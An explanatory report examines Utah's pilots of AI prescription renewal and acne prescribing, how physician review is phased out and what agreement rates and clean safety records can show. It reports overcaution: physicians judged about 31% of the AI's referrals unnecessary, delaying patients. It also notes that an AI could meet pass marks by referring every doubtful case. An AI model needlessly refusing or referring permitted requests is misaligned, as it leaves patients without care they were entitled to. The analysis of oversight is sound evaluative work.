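# What Evidence Should Exist Before AI Prescribes Without Physician Review

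## What changes when no doctor reviews a prescription

American law allows only licensed professionals to prescribe medicine. In 2026, Utah began letting AI systems question patients, judge whether a medicine is suitable and draft the prescription. For now, a doctor approves each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy. The companies involved and the state intend to drop that step if the early results look good enough. The AI would then be prescribing autonomously, which means issuing prescriptions without a clinician's prior approval.

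Doctronic, the company behind the first of these systems, made its case in a proposal that is part of its contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, both sides signed the agreement in October 2025. The company argued that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of their territory. A renewal through Doctronic costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), and doesn't require the patient to drive anywhere or take time off work.

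Alan Smith, the family physician who heads Utah's medical licensing board, sees it differently. Speaking for himself in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said that when patients return after six months, he often finds their history or situation has changed. Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer in the meantime.

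### Renewals, dose changes and initial prescriptions

How much the AI has to get right depends on the kind of prescription. A renewal gives the patient more of the same medicine, with no change of treatment. A clinician has already made the diagnosis, picked the drug and set the dose, and the patient has been taking it. The AI only has to find out whether anything has happened since that makes the medicine unsuitable.

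A dose change requires more than a renewal does. To double a patient's dose of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, the prescriber needs a recent blood pressure reading and some idea of why the current dose isn't working. For an initial prescription, the first for a patient's condition, the prescriber must diagnose the condition, choose among treatments, and check for reasons this patient should avoid the drug, all without any record of how the patient tolerates it. Good results on renewals are therefore weak evidence that an AI can safely change doses or write initial prescriptions.

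### The Utah pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives certain rules for a limited, monitored trial of a product. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. The pilot, announced on January 6, 2026, covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days. It excludes controlled substances, dose changes and new prescriptions. The formulary, the list of medicines the system may prescribe, began with 192 items and has since lost two, the headache drug butalbital and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. Legion Health and August AI have similar renewal agreements.

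Nolla Health went a step further with initial prescriptions for acne, announcing its authorization on October 5, 2026 (ABC News, *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months from launch. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* allows Nolla's AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe oral drugs, and it must block or refer minors, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne.

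Much of the press coverage overstated the AI's independence from doctors. In February, *Utah's AI Prescription Renewal Pilot Could Inform Policy* (Ghosh and Godfrey, 2026) described renewals "without direct physician involvement". In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) said the AI was renewing prescriptions "without a doctor", and in October *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) used the same phrase about Nolla. The state contributed to this with its own announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), which referred to "autonomous AI" and called Doctronic the first AI to legally prescribe routine refills.

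Both pilots begin with doctors approving every prescription. In April the state told the medical board that a licensed physician was reviewing and approving every Doctronic renewal before it went to a pharmacy (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Nolla's first stage requires approval from two independent physicians. The most recent direct statement about Doctronic's phase is from August 2026, when co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said there were still "doctors in the loop" (Fierce Healthcare, *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

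Less is known about what happened after August. Doctronic's first term ran out in October 2026, and either an extension or a move to the second phase requires a new state decision. As of early December, no public announcement of either is known. In November, Nonalgorithmic described volunteer clinicians still reviewing the company's results for the state. So there is no public sign yet that any AI in Utah has prescribed without a doctor's prior approval.

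### One renewal, from the questions to the pharmacy

Suppose a woman in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril. Under the workflow in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Doctronic, she opens a free account, learns that she is dealing with an AI, and proves her identity through an outside verification service. She then uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. Image recognition software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches hers. If that fails, the process ends and she gets an email address for technical support.

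Next the system searches Surescripts, a national database of prescription records, for the most recent version of her prescription. If another doctor raised her dose last month, the photograph and the database will conflict, and the system must refer the case to a doctor instead of deciding itself.

If the records match, the AI takes a history. It asks:

- exactly which medicine she takes, how much, how often and by what route
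- what condition it is for
- whether it is working
- whether she has noticed side effects
- what other medicines and supplements she takes
- what has changed in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests she was due
- whether she has any allergies
- whether she has symptoms that bear on the drug or the condition

The system then applies clinical guidelines to the patient's answers and either approves the renewal or refers her. An approved renewal goes to her chosen pharmacy, labeled as AI-generated. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician, and the patient can ask for a human at any point.

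Nearly everything in that history comes from the patient's own account. Nobody involved has taken her blood pressure, the one measurement that shows whether lisinopril is working. Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that the pharmacist, unlike the AI, can take it.

### Where a doctor can step in

Suppose she mentions a potassium supplement she started in the spring. Lisinopril also raises potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so a careful doctor would want a blood test before renewing the prescription. The AI approves the renewal without one. What happens next depends on the kind of review.

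| Kind of review | When a doctor looks | What the doctor can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | Before the pharmacy receives anything | Refuse the renewal, question her, or ask for the blood test |
| Review after issue | Soon after each prescription has gone out | Call the pharmacy, or call her if she has collected the tablets |
| Sampled review | After the fact, for a share of prescriptions | The same, if hers is in the sample |
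| No review | Only if the AI, the patient or the pharmacist asks | Nothing, unless somebody asks |

Doctronic's three phases follow the first three rows in order. By the definition above, autonomous prescribing starts in the second phase, when the tablets can reach the patient before a doctor has seen the case. How long before is unclear. The state told the medical board that review would come "soon after" issue and the contract calls it retrospective, but neither gives a number of hours. (Fierce Healthcare described the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. Under the signed contract, doctors check all of them.)

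In the third phase, doctors review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. That can be a sensible way to estimate how often the system errs, but it does almost nothing to protect the woman with the potassium supplement, because there is at least a 90% chance that no doctor ever looks at her case. Utah has not authorized the arrangement in the last row of the table for anyone, but for most patients the difference between it and the third phase is hard to see.

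A prescription can carry a doctor's name without that doctor having reviewed it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, every prescription in the pilots goes out under the name and license of a physician, who approves it either directly or through a protocol that physicians have set for the AI. When approval comes through a protocol, the named physician may never have heard of the patient.

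### Whose safety record is it?

While doctors check every case, the results belong to the AI and the doctors together. A little arithmetic brings out the difficulty. Let e be the share of requests that the AI wrongly approves, and c the share of those wrong approvals that the reviewing doctor catches. The share of requests that end in a wrong renewal reaching a patient is then

e × (1 − c)

Suppose one system wrongly approves 20 of every 1,000 requests, and the doctors reviewing them catch 90% of the mistakes. A second system wrongly approves only 4 of every 1,000, but its doctors catch half. In both cases, two wrong renewals per 1,000 requests reach patients, so the two pilots would look equally safe during the first phase to anyone counting harm. Without the doctors, the first system would send out 20 wrong renewals per 1,000 requests and the second would send out 4.

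The doctors' rejections help somewhat in telling such systems apart, since the first would have 18 per 1,000 and the second only 2. But a log of rejections includes only what the doctors caught. Two rejections per 1,000 might mean that the AI is nearly faultless, or that the doctors are missing most of its errors. The second is a real possibility when reviewers depend on the history the AI collected. If the AI never asked about supplements, the doctor reading the transcript will not learn about the potassium either. And when a doctor blocks a renewal, the patient never takes those tablets, so nobody finds out whether they would have hurt her.

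About three months after the program's launch, Utah said in its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. At that point, a licensed practitioner still had to authorize every request. When the medical board asked for a suspension in April, the state refused, saying that the program was already operating at the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every decision. That is a fair defense of the first phase, but it doesn't support the second, which removes that review. The American College of Physicians similarly told the board's chair that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

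The pilot's phases help with this problem, provided that somebody records what happens to the patients. In the second phase, the AI's own decisions reach patients for the first time, and doctors still review each one afterward. The contract's benchmarks for that phase are the AI's approval rate, its agreement with physicians, successful transmission to the pharmacy, and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a doctor. The company must also report any harm it becomes aware of. A systematic review of clinical outcomes comes only in the third phase and happens once a year, though the pilot's first term was 12 months.

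### Four terms for weighing the evidence

A patient outcome is what happens to the patient, such as a hospital admission, a bleed or controlled blood pressure. For the woman on lisinopril, the outcome would be whether she is hospitalized for dangerously high potassium during the 90 days the renewal covers.

A surrogate measure stands in for a patient outcome that is slow, rare or expensive to observe. One example is the share of lisinopril renewals in which a reviewing doctor accepts the AI's decision. All the benchmarks just listed are surrogates at best.

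A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, given the number of cases reviewed. If reviewers find 4 wrong approvals among 200 renewals, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 5%.

A comparator is the standard a new method has to meet. A study might compare hospital admissions among patients who renew prescriptions through the AI with admissions among similar patients who renew through their own doctor's office.

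Much of the dispute over Utah is about what the AI should be compared with. Smith compares it with a visit at which a doctor notices that something has changed, and a few questions on a phone look thin beside that. In Doctronic's proposal, the comparison is with a busy office that renews prescriptions without speaking to the patient, and the AI might well be more thorough. Pavelle has also pointed to patients who get no renewal at all, telling Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem of people not taking their medicines comes from friction in getting the prescription. Each comparison is legitimate and needs its own data. In its update three months after launch, the state wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

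## What agreement with doctors can show

Most of the published evidence on Doctronic's system consists of agreement rates, meaning the share of cases in which a reviewing doctor accepts the AI's decision or would have made the same one. Agreement is a surrogate measure that is easy to collect while a doctor still has to review every case.

Before the pilot began, Doctronic gave Utah's regulators a comparison of its AI with human clinicians in 500 urgent care cases, in which the treatment plans matched 99.2% of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the study impressed the state's Department of Commerce and convinced Doctronic's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely.

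### The 500 urgent care visits

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) compared notes written by Doctronic's chatbot with notes written by clinicians for 500 consecutive telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first typed answers to the chatbot, which wrote a note with a history, at least four possible diagnoses, and a plan for tests and treatment. The patient then had a video visit with a clinician, who wrote a separate note. The top diagnosis matched in 405 visits (81%), and the treatment plans were compatible in 496 (99.2%).

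It may seem odd that the plans matched more often than the diagnoses. Part of the explanation is innocent, since a patient with a viral sore throat and a patient with a cold get much the same advice. But the result also depends on what counted as a match, and the judge of that was GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. The researchers published their instructions to it in full. GPT-4 was to call two treatment plans consistent if, for example:

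- they used different drugs of the same class, such as ibuprofen and naproxen
- one called for a test before treatment and the other didn't, as long as both arrived at the same treatment
- one contained all the key elements of the other and added more
- one was only a phrase or a sentence, and the general approach was similar

These rules are defensible for checking whether the AI and the clinician were thinking similarly, but they are far too loose for judging a prescriber. Whether a patient needs a blood test before getting more lisinopril is often the whole decision, yet under these rules a plan with the test can count as matching a plan without it.

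One of the sample cases in the paper's appendix shows how much the rules can hide. A 41-year-old woman had a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. Doctronic's first diagnosis was a viral infection, and it proposed a strep test, with amoxicillin only if the test was positive. The clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep, and decided to treat the mother for strep without waiting for a test. GPT-4 called the two plans consistent. (The judge's mistakes didn't all favor the company. In another sample case it failed a pair of plans that both called for the same endoscopy.)

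The instructions for diagnoses were loose too. A note that diagnosed "leg swelling" would count as a match for one that diagnosed deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that can kill. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the paired notes from 0 to 10, the average was 6.1, which is in the range they had assigned to moderate differences.

The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 98.1% to 99.8% for the match between plans. That interval accounts for chance in which 500 patients turned up, but not for the possibility that GPT-4 judged the plans too leniently. One way to measure leniency, which the paper doesn't include, would be to pair each AI note with the clinician's note for a different patient and see how often GPT-4 still found the plans consistent. That might happen fairly often, because coughs, colds, sore throats, flu and sinus infections made up at least 112 of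 the 500 visits.

The clinicians weren't working independently either, because each received the AI's note before meeting the patient. In all four sample cases, the clinician's history begins with "See intake" instead of an account of the illness. In the sore throat case, the clinician's written plan was to go over the plan from the intake with the patient, so GPT-4 was comparing the AI's plan with a note that referred to a plan the patient already had. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the AI's note first may have made the clinicians more likely to reach the AI's conclusions, and they recommend a study of clinicians who haven't seen the note.

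One physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes in which GPT-4 had found that the top diagnoses differed. (405 matches out of 500 would leave 95, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.) The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 pairs and the clinician's in 9, judged the diagnoses to be the same in 36, and couldn't decide in 17. In one case where the physician preferred the AI's note, a woman had pain in her side a week after finishing antibiotics for a urinary infection. Doctronic recommended urine tests and a scan, while the clinician advised ibuprofen and watching for other symptoms.

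That is a point in the AI's favor, but the physician could tell from the format which notes the AI had written. There was also only one reviewer, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed. The physician reviewed only the mismatches, and counting 36 of them as matches would raise the match on diagnosis from 81% to about 88%. Nobody reviewed the 405 matches in the same way, and some might have been false matches, such as leg swelling paired with a clot. Humans had looked at some randomly selected pairs while the team was developing its instructions, but the paper doesn't give the number or the results.

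Finally, the visits were to diagnose new complaints, not to renew prescriptions. The AI's main diagnosis was high blood pressure in about 9 of the 500 visits and an underactive thyroid in 5, although both are typical of the long-term conditions for which people renew prescriptions. A system could be excellent at recognizing sinusitis and still fail to ask a patient on a blood thinner about a recent ulcer.

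Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, state the main limitation of their findings, which is that they show "agreement, not accuracy." They had no information on what happened to the patients. The study is reasonable evidence that the chatbot can take a history and produce a sensible list of possible diagnoses, but it offers very little support for letting the chatbot renew blood thinners unsupervised.

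### Utah's first five months

The pilot itself has produced more relevant figures. In May 2026 the state released results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewal recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. When the AI referred a case, physicians thought it was right 69% of the time and overly cautious 31%.

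Fierce Healthcare called the sample small, but neither it nor ACDIS nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gave the number of cases. The state should have that number, because its contract with Doctronic, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, requires monthly counts of the requests that the AI accepted and denied, the number of each that a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. Without the number of cases, outsiders can't calculate a confidence interval, and 91% could mean 91 approvals out of 100 or 910 out of 1,000.

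The most impressive figure was 97%, the share of renewals that at least one of two physicians found appropriate. The second physician looked at a case when the first didn't accept the renewal. Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician accepted 91, and the second accepted about 6 of the other 9.

The trouble is that only the disputed cases got a second look. If a is the share that the first physician accepts, and r is the share of disputed cases that the second physician accepts, then the combined rate is

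a + (1 − a) × r

With a at 91% and r at two thirds, this gives 97%. Because r can't be negative, the second look can never lower the figure. A second physician who decided by tossing a coin would have raised it from 91% to 95.5%.

Suppose second physicians had reviewed all 100 renewals and, like the first physicians, accepted 91. They accepted 6 of the 9 disputed renewals, so they would have accepted 85 of the others and questioned 6 that the first physicians had accepted. At least one physician would then have accepted 97 renewals, but both would have accepted only 85. The real number is unknown, because 85 assumes that the second physicians would have been as strict as the first. But the 97% figure counts every renewal that either physician accepted, which is the most favorable way to combine two opinions. A state deciding whether to end physician review should also want to know how many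 renewals both physicians would accept.

There is a reasonable argument for the second look, since some doctors order more tests than they need to and it would be unfair to count every such request against the AI. But the second physician was judging from the information the AI had gathered, which the first physician had considered incomplete. If one doctor wants a potassium level and another says it isn't necessary, measuring the potassium would show who was right. The published results don't show whether anyone took such measurements.

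Unnecessary referrals matter too, although they are less dangerous. Physicians thought about 9 of every 100 requests had been referred unnecessarily (31% of the 28 referred), and those patients had to wait for a doctor or go elsewhere. The state wrote in its data sheet that "overcaution is appropriate and welcome" in a new system and that it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but the AI can't separate the unnecessary referrals from the necessary ones in advance, so a version tuned to approve more would probably also approve some requests that it had been right to refer. The company would have to measure agreement again, because the 91% would no longer describe the system.

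### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who approve nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if they choose their few refusals at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected if each person kept their own overall approval rate but chose which cases to approve at random.

The Utah percentages are enough to fill in the table that kappa requires. Here are the results for every 100 requests, using the first physician's opinion and treating "overly cautious" as a sign that the physician would have renewed:

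| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 65.5 | 6.5 | 72 |
| AI refers to a doctor | 8.7 | 19.3 | 28 |
| Total | 74.2 | 25.8 | 100 |

The AI and the physician agree in the top left and bottom right cells, which add up to 84.8%. If their decisions were unrelated, they would both choose renewal in 72% × 74.2% of cases and both hold back in 28% × 25.8%, for a total of 60.6%. Kappa is then

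(observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.848 − 0.606) ÷ (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a kappa of 1 means agreement is perfect. The AI's kappa of 0.61 means its agreement with doctors was about three fifths of the way from chance to perfect.

This is a real achievement. A program that approved every request would have agreed with the physicians about 74% of the time, and its kappa would be 0. Doctronic's AI was sorting the cases, and its approvals were a good deal more acceptable to physicians than a random selection of requests would have been. (The physicians could see what the AI had recommended, though, so some of the agreement may come from their deferring to it.)

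Kappa counts an unnecessary referral and a dangerous approval as equally bad. Any flaws in the reviews also affect it. If we replace the 91% in the table with the 97% from the second look, kappa rises to 0.71, even though the AI has made the same decisions about the same patients.

### Do doctors agree with each other?

Utah has a good answer to anyone who worries about the 9%, which is that doctors disagree among themselves. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical licensing board, the state wrote that reviewers were agreeing with the AI "as often as they agree with each other." If that's true, a patient whose renewal the AI approves is in much the same position as one who happens to get one doctor instead of another.

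The slides give no figures for this, so any support has to come from the published results. Measuring how often doctors agree with each other requires two of them to judge the same cases. In the published results, a second physician reviewed a renewal only when the first had questioned it, and sided with the first only about one time in three. Those were the hardest cases, so this figure understates how often doctors agree in general.

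The missing number is how many of the 91 renewals accepted by the first physician a second physician would have questioned. Call it x. Across all 100 recommended renewals, the two physicians would agree on the 3 that both questioned and the 91 − x that both accepted, or 94 − x in total. The AI and the first physician agreed on 91, so the state's claim is exactly right if x is 3. If the second physicians were as strict as the first, they would also have questioned 9 renewals, making x 6. The doctors would then agree with each other on 88, slightly less often than the first physician agreed with the AI.

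So the claim is plausible for renewals that the AI recommended. Physicians agreed with the AI on only 69% of referrals, and the published results include no comparison between doctors for those cases.

With x at 6, the two physicians would each question 9 of every 100 renewals, with only 3 in common. They would agree on 88% of the renewals, but kappa would be only about 0.27 because of that small overlap. Doctors who differ this much can't reliably find the few bad approvals among many good ones, and the agreement rate depends entirely on their judgment.

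Equal rates of disagreement can also hide very different mistakes. Two doctors might disagree about 9 patients in 100 because they have different views on how recent a cholesterol test should be, while an AI might disagree with both of them just as often because it overlooks kidney disease. Utah has some evidence that the disagreements in its pilot were less serious than that. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that they posed no risk, minor risk, or minor-to-moderate risk. Doctronic did the analysis itself, but it used a published scale for rating medical risk, and the result is more informative than another percentage would be. However, the analysis covers only the mistakes that a reviewer noticed.

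### Mistakes that doctors and AI share

If the AI approves a renewal it shouldn't and the doctor accepts it, the case counts as agreement. This matters more if the AI and the doctor often make mistakes about the same patients, and a study of a different system suggests that they do.

*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues) examined 461 visits in June and July 2024 to a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a hospital system in Los Angeles. An AI from K Health questioned each patient by chat, read the patient's health record, and suggested a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and could scroll down to view the AI's suggestions, but the researchers don't know how many physicians did.

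The AI and the physician agreed in 262 of the visits, or 56.8%. That is far below Doctronic's 99.2%, but the rule for agreement was much stricter. Any difference in the group of diagnoses, the drug, the dose, the tests or the referrals made the visit a mismatch. The gap largely reflects the different rules and is almost no evidence of which AI is better. A strict rule can also count two reasonable approaches as a disagreement, as UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* pointed out.

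Zeltzer and colleagues then had four experienced physicians grade the matches as well as the mismatches, which the Doctronic study and the Utah pilot did not do. The physicians graded all 199 mismatched visits and a random 85 of the 262 matched ones, and the researchers gave each graded match about three times the weight to make up for the sampling. At least two physicians graded each visit, and a third joined when their scores were far apart. They rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the treating physicians' decisions potentially harmful.

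The overlap between the AI's and the physicians' potentially harmful decisions is important for Utah. In 1.8% of visits, the graders rated both the AI's recommendation and the physician's decision potentially harmful. If these errors were independent, that would have happened in about 0.13% of visits (2.8% × 4.6%), so the overlap was roughly 14 times as common as chance would predict. The physician's decision was potentially harmful in about 8 of the roughly 13 visits where the AI's recommendation was.

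These numbers are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 1.8% runs from 0.8% to 4.4%, but even the low end is about six times what chance would predict. The AI and the physician might also have made different mistakes about the same patient, which a comparison of their decisions would have revealed. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a doctor's decision is an independent check on the AI's.

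The AI and the doctor may both be wrong for several reasons. Some patients are difficult for everyone. The doctor may also defer to the AI, which is known as automation bias and which the American College of Physicians raised in its letter to Utah's licensing board. Or both may lack the same fact. In some of the K Health visits where the graders preferred the physician's decision, the patient had told the physician something on video that wasn't in the chat, such as a recent case of COVID-19. The clinician in the Doctronic study learned about the daughter's strep the same way. A physician who reviews a Utah renewal using only the information the AI gathered can't learn such facts from the patient. The missing fact may also be in the records of the patient's regular doctor. In May, the state considered whether to make access to those records a condition of the pilot (Utah Office of Artificial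 Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

Agreement rates can also understate the quality of the AI's decisions. Zeltzer and colleagues examined 111 visits in which the AI and the physician disagreed and graders scored them differently, rating at least one inadequate or worse. The AI scored higher in 71 of these, often because the physician had departed from guidelines, for instance by prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection. An AI that copied those prescriptions would have agreed with physicians more often but provided worse care.

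The K Health study has its own weaknesses. The graders knew which recommendations came from the AI. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. The graders agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.756, but that figure is based on final scores, which they recorded after discussing the visits they had scored very differently. Nobody followed up the patients, so the "potentially harmful" ratings reflect doctors' opinions rather than observed harm.

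### A fairer test of agreement

Utah could fix much of this without slowing the pilot down. The easiest change is to hide the AI's recommendation until the reviewing physician, who has to read the case anyway, has made a decision. If the physician then agreed with the AI, it couldn't be because they had deferred to its recommendation.

Second physicians should also review some of the renewals that the first physician accepted. Suppose the AI recommends 1,000 renewals, and the first physician accepts 910 and questions 90. Second physicians review all 90, mixed with a random fifth of the accepted renewals (182), without knowing what the AI or the first physician decided. Suppose they accept 60 of the 90 and question 6 of the 182. Six of 182 corresponds to about 30 of the full 910, so the state could report that both physicians accepted 88% of the renewals, at least one accepted 97%, and both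 questioned 3%. It could also measure directly how often doctors agree with each other. This would require 272 second opinions instead of 90.

The results would need to be reported separately for different kinds of medicine, with case counts for each. An overall agreement rate of 91% could combine 95% for cholesterol drugs with 60% for blood thinners. If most requests were for cholesterol drugs, the low rate for blood thinners would barely affect the average. It would also help if some reviewers didn't work for Doctronic.

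Blind review still wouldn't catch mistakes caused by missing information, because every physician would be reading the same incomplete history. To find such mistakes, a clinician could take a random sample of the renewals that everyone accepted, get the records from each patient's regular doctor, and phone the patient to go through the medicines again. The reviewers could then grade each decision's potential for harm, as the K Health graders did, but with information the original history left out, such as the potassium supplement.

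## How many reviewed cases should come before review ends

The state has to choose how many of the AI's decisions doctors must review before they can stop. Doctronic's original contract required doctors to review renewals before they were issued for the first 250 patients and after they were issued for the next 1,000. After that, doctors would review a sample. In both of the first two phases, doctors judge whether the renewal was appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, how well it screened for drug interactions, and how well it asked and reasoned about symptoms.

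### The phases of each pilot

The original contract's first phase covers 250 patients in total, as Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) and *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reported. Two other accounts said that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, a rule that is not in the contract. These were Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (January 2026), which cited a Politico report, and the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

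The state has since changed the contract. According to the FAQ of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each medication group now moves to the second phase separately, once it reaches 250 prescriptions and the office approves. The press version therefore matches the current contract, though not the original.

The new rule is much stricter. Doctronic's formulary sorts its medicines into nine classes, including cardiovascular, metabolic and mental health. If these are the rule's medication groups, doctors will have to approve 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list reaches the second phase.

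The new rule also counts prescriptions, whereas the original contract counted patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. A man who renews three heart medicines in one evening adds three to the count. But if the AI didn't ask about his kidneys, all three prescriptions share that mistake, and the state learns less from them than it would from three separate patients.

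Like Fierce Healthcare, Dinsmore and the conference organizer HLTH (2026) wrongly wrote that doctors would check only about 10% of cases once the first phase ended. The state's list of contract changes doesn't include dropping the full review for the next 1,000 patients.

Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants, has similar phases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a physician approves the first 250 requests before prescriptions are issued, reviews the next 1,000 afterward, and then checks a random sample each month. August AI's renewal pilot had not begun in early October. The state's FAQ describes August's pilot as also moving from review before prescriptions are issued to sending them directly, but it doesn't include case numbers.

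Nolla has the shortest first stage, at 100 patients. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI then issues prescriptions itself for 500 patients, and a physician reviews its decisions daily during that stage and checks a sample every week afterward. It isn't clear whether the 500 include the first 100. The state's FAQ describes less frequent reviews for pilots of this type, with weekly reviews in the second stage and a monthly sample of at least 10% in the third.

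| Pilot | Review before issue | Review after issue | Sampled review | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients, now 250 prescriptions per medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% each month | None stated |
| Legion | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random, monthly | Over 98% agreement, then over 99% |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly, or at least 10% monthly | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |

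### Pass marks

Doctronic's contract sets no required level for any of its benchmarks. In April the Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the medical board that Doctronic had to demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase could start, again without giving a number. According to the state's FAQ, a clinical AI ordinarily has to meet a numeric agreement rate and can't advance if it misses a benchmark. But the published terms for Doctronic leave that decision to the office's judgment.

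Doctronic's early results would have failed both of the other companies' pass marks. Its reviewers accepted 91% of the recommended renewals, while Nolla needs 95% and Legion more than 98%. If a second physician's approval also counts, Doctronic's rate rises to 97%, which would meet Nolla's mark but not Legion's. The comparison is a little unfair because Doctronic's formulary is much broader, but it shows that a pass mark means little unless it specifies whose opinion counts. Nolla's mark may also be easy to meet, since the company told ASCO AI in Oncology that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its treatment recommendations.

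Chance also affects whether an AI passes. To exceed 98% agreement in 250 requests, Legion can have at most 4 disagreements. If physicians would disagree with its AI 3% of the time over the long run, the AI would fall short of the standard but still pass about 13% of the time. An AI with a true disagreement rate of 1% would fail about 11% of the time. Those error rates are tolerable for a first stage, especially with 1,000 more cases to follow.

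A more serious problem is that two doctors may agree with each other less than 98% of the time. Utah's claim about Doctronic's reviewers implies a rate of about 91%. If that is right, an AI exactly as good as one of those doctors would almost certainly fail Legion's test, though doctors may agree more about stable patients on antidepressants than about everything on Doctronic's list. A company could also reach 98% by making its AI refer every doubtful case, which would be safe but inconvenient, or by employing reviewers who accept nearly anything, and the agreement rate wouldn't show which it had done.

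### The rule of three

Whatever the pass mark, the number of cases limits what a clean record can show. Suppose doctors examine n renewals and find no harm. Let p be the true share of renewals that cause harm. If the cases are independent, the chance that all n turn out harmless is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit on the harm rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. With any higher rate, such a clean record would be less than 5% likely. To find the limit, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides:

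n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which leaves

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. Here is what it gives for the pilots:

| Cases without harm | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | Nolla's first stage |
| 250 | 1.2% | First phase for Legion, and for each Doctronic medication group |
| 500 | 0.6% | Nolla's second stage |
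| 1,000 | 0.3% | Second phase for Doctronic and Legion |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | None of the pilots |

The limit is an upper bound on the harm rate, not an estimate of it. An AI that harms no one in 250 cases might be perfectly safe. But an AI that harms 1 patient in 1,000 would also have about a 78% chance of harming no one in 250 cases, so a clean record of that length does little to distinguish them. The difference becomes important as the service grows. A record of 1,000 cases without harm can only just rule out a harm rate of 0.3%, and at that rate 100,000 renewals would harm about 300 patients.

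A single harm raises the number of cases needed. Ruling out a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases if none causes harm and about 47,000 if one does.

The rule assumes that someone would notice the harm. In the first phase, doctors block bad renewals before they can hurt patients, so the state would have to count dangerous approvals instead, meaning AI approvals that would have put the patient at serious risk. If the reviewing doctors recognize only half of these, 250 cases with none found provide only as much evidence as 125 would, and the upper limit doubles to 2.4%. In the second phase, the state can count harm to patients, but it has to wait long enough for harm to appear, so it can't yet count a patient who received a 90-day supply yesterday as unharmed.

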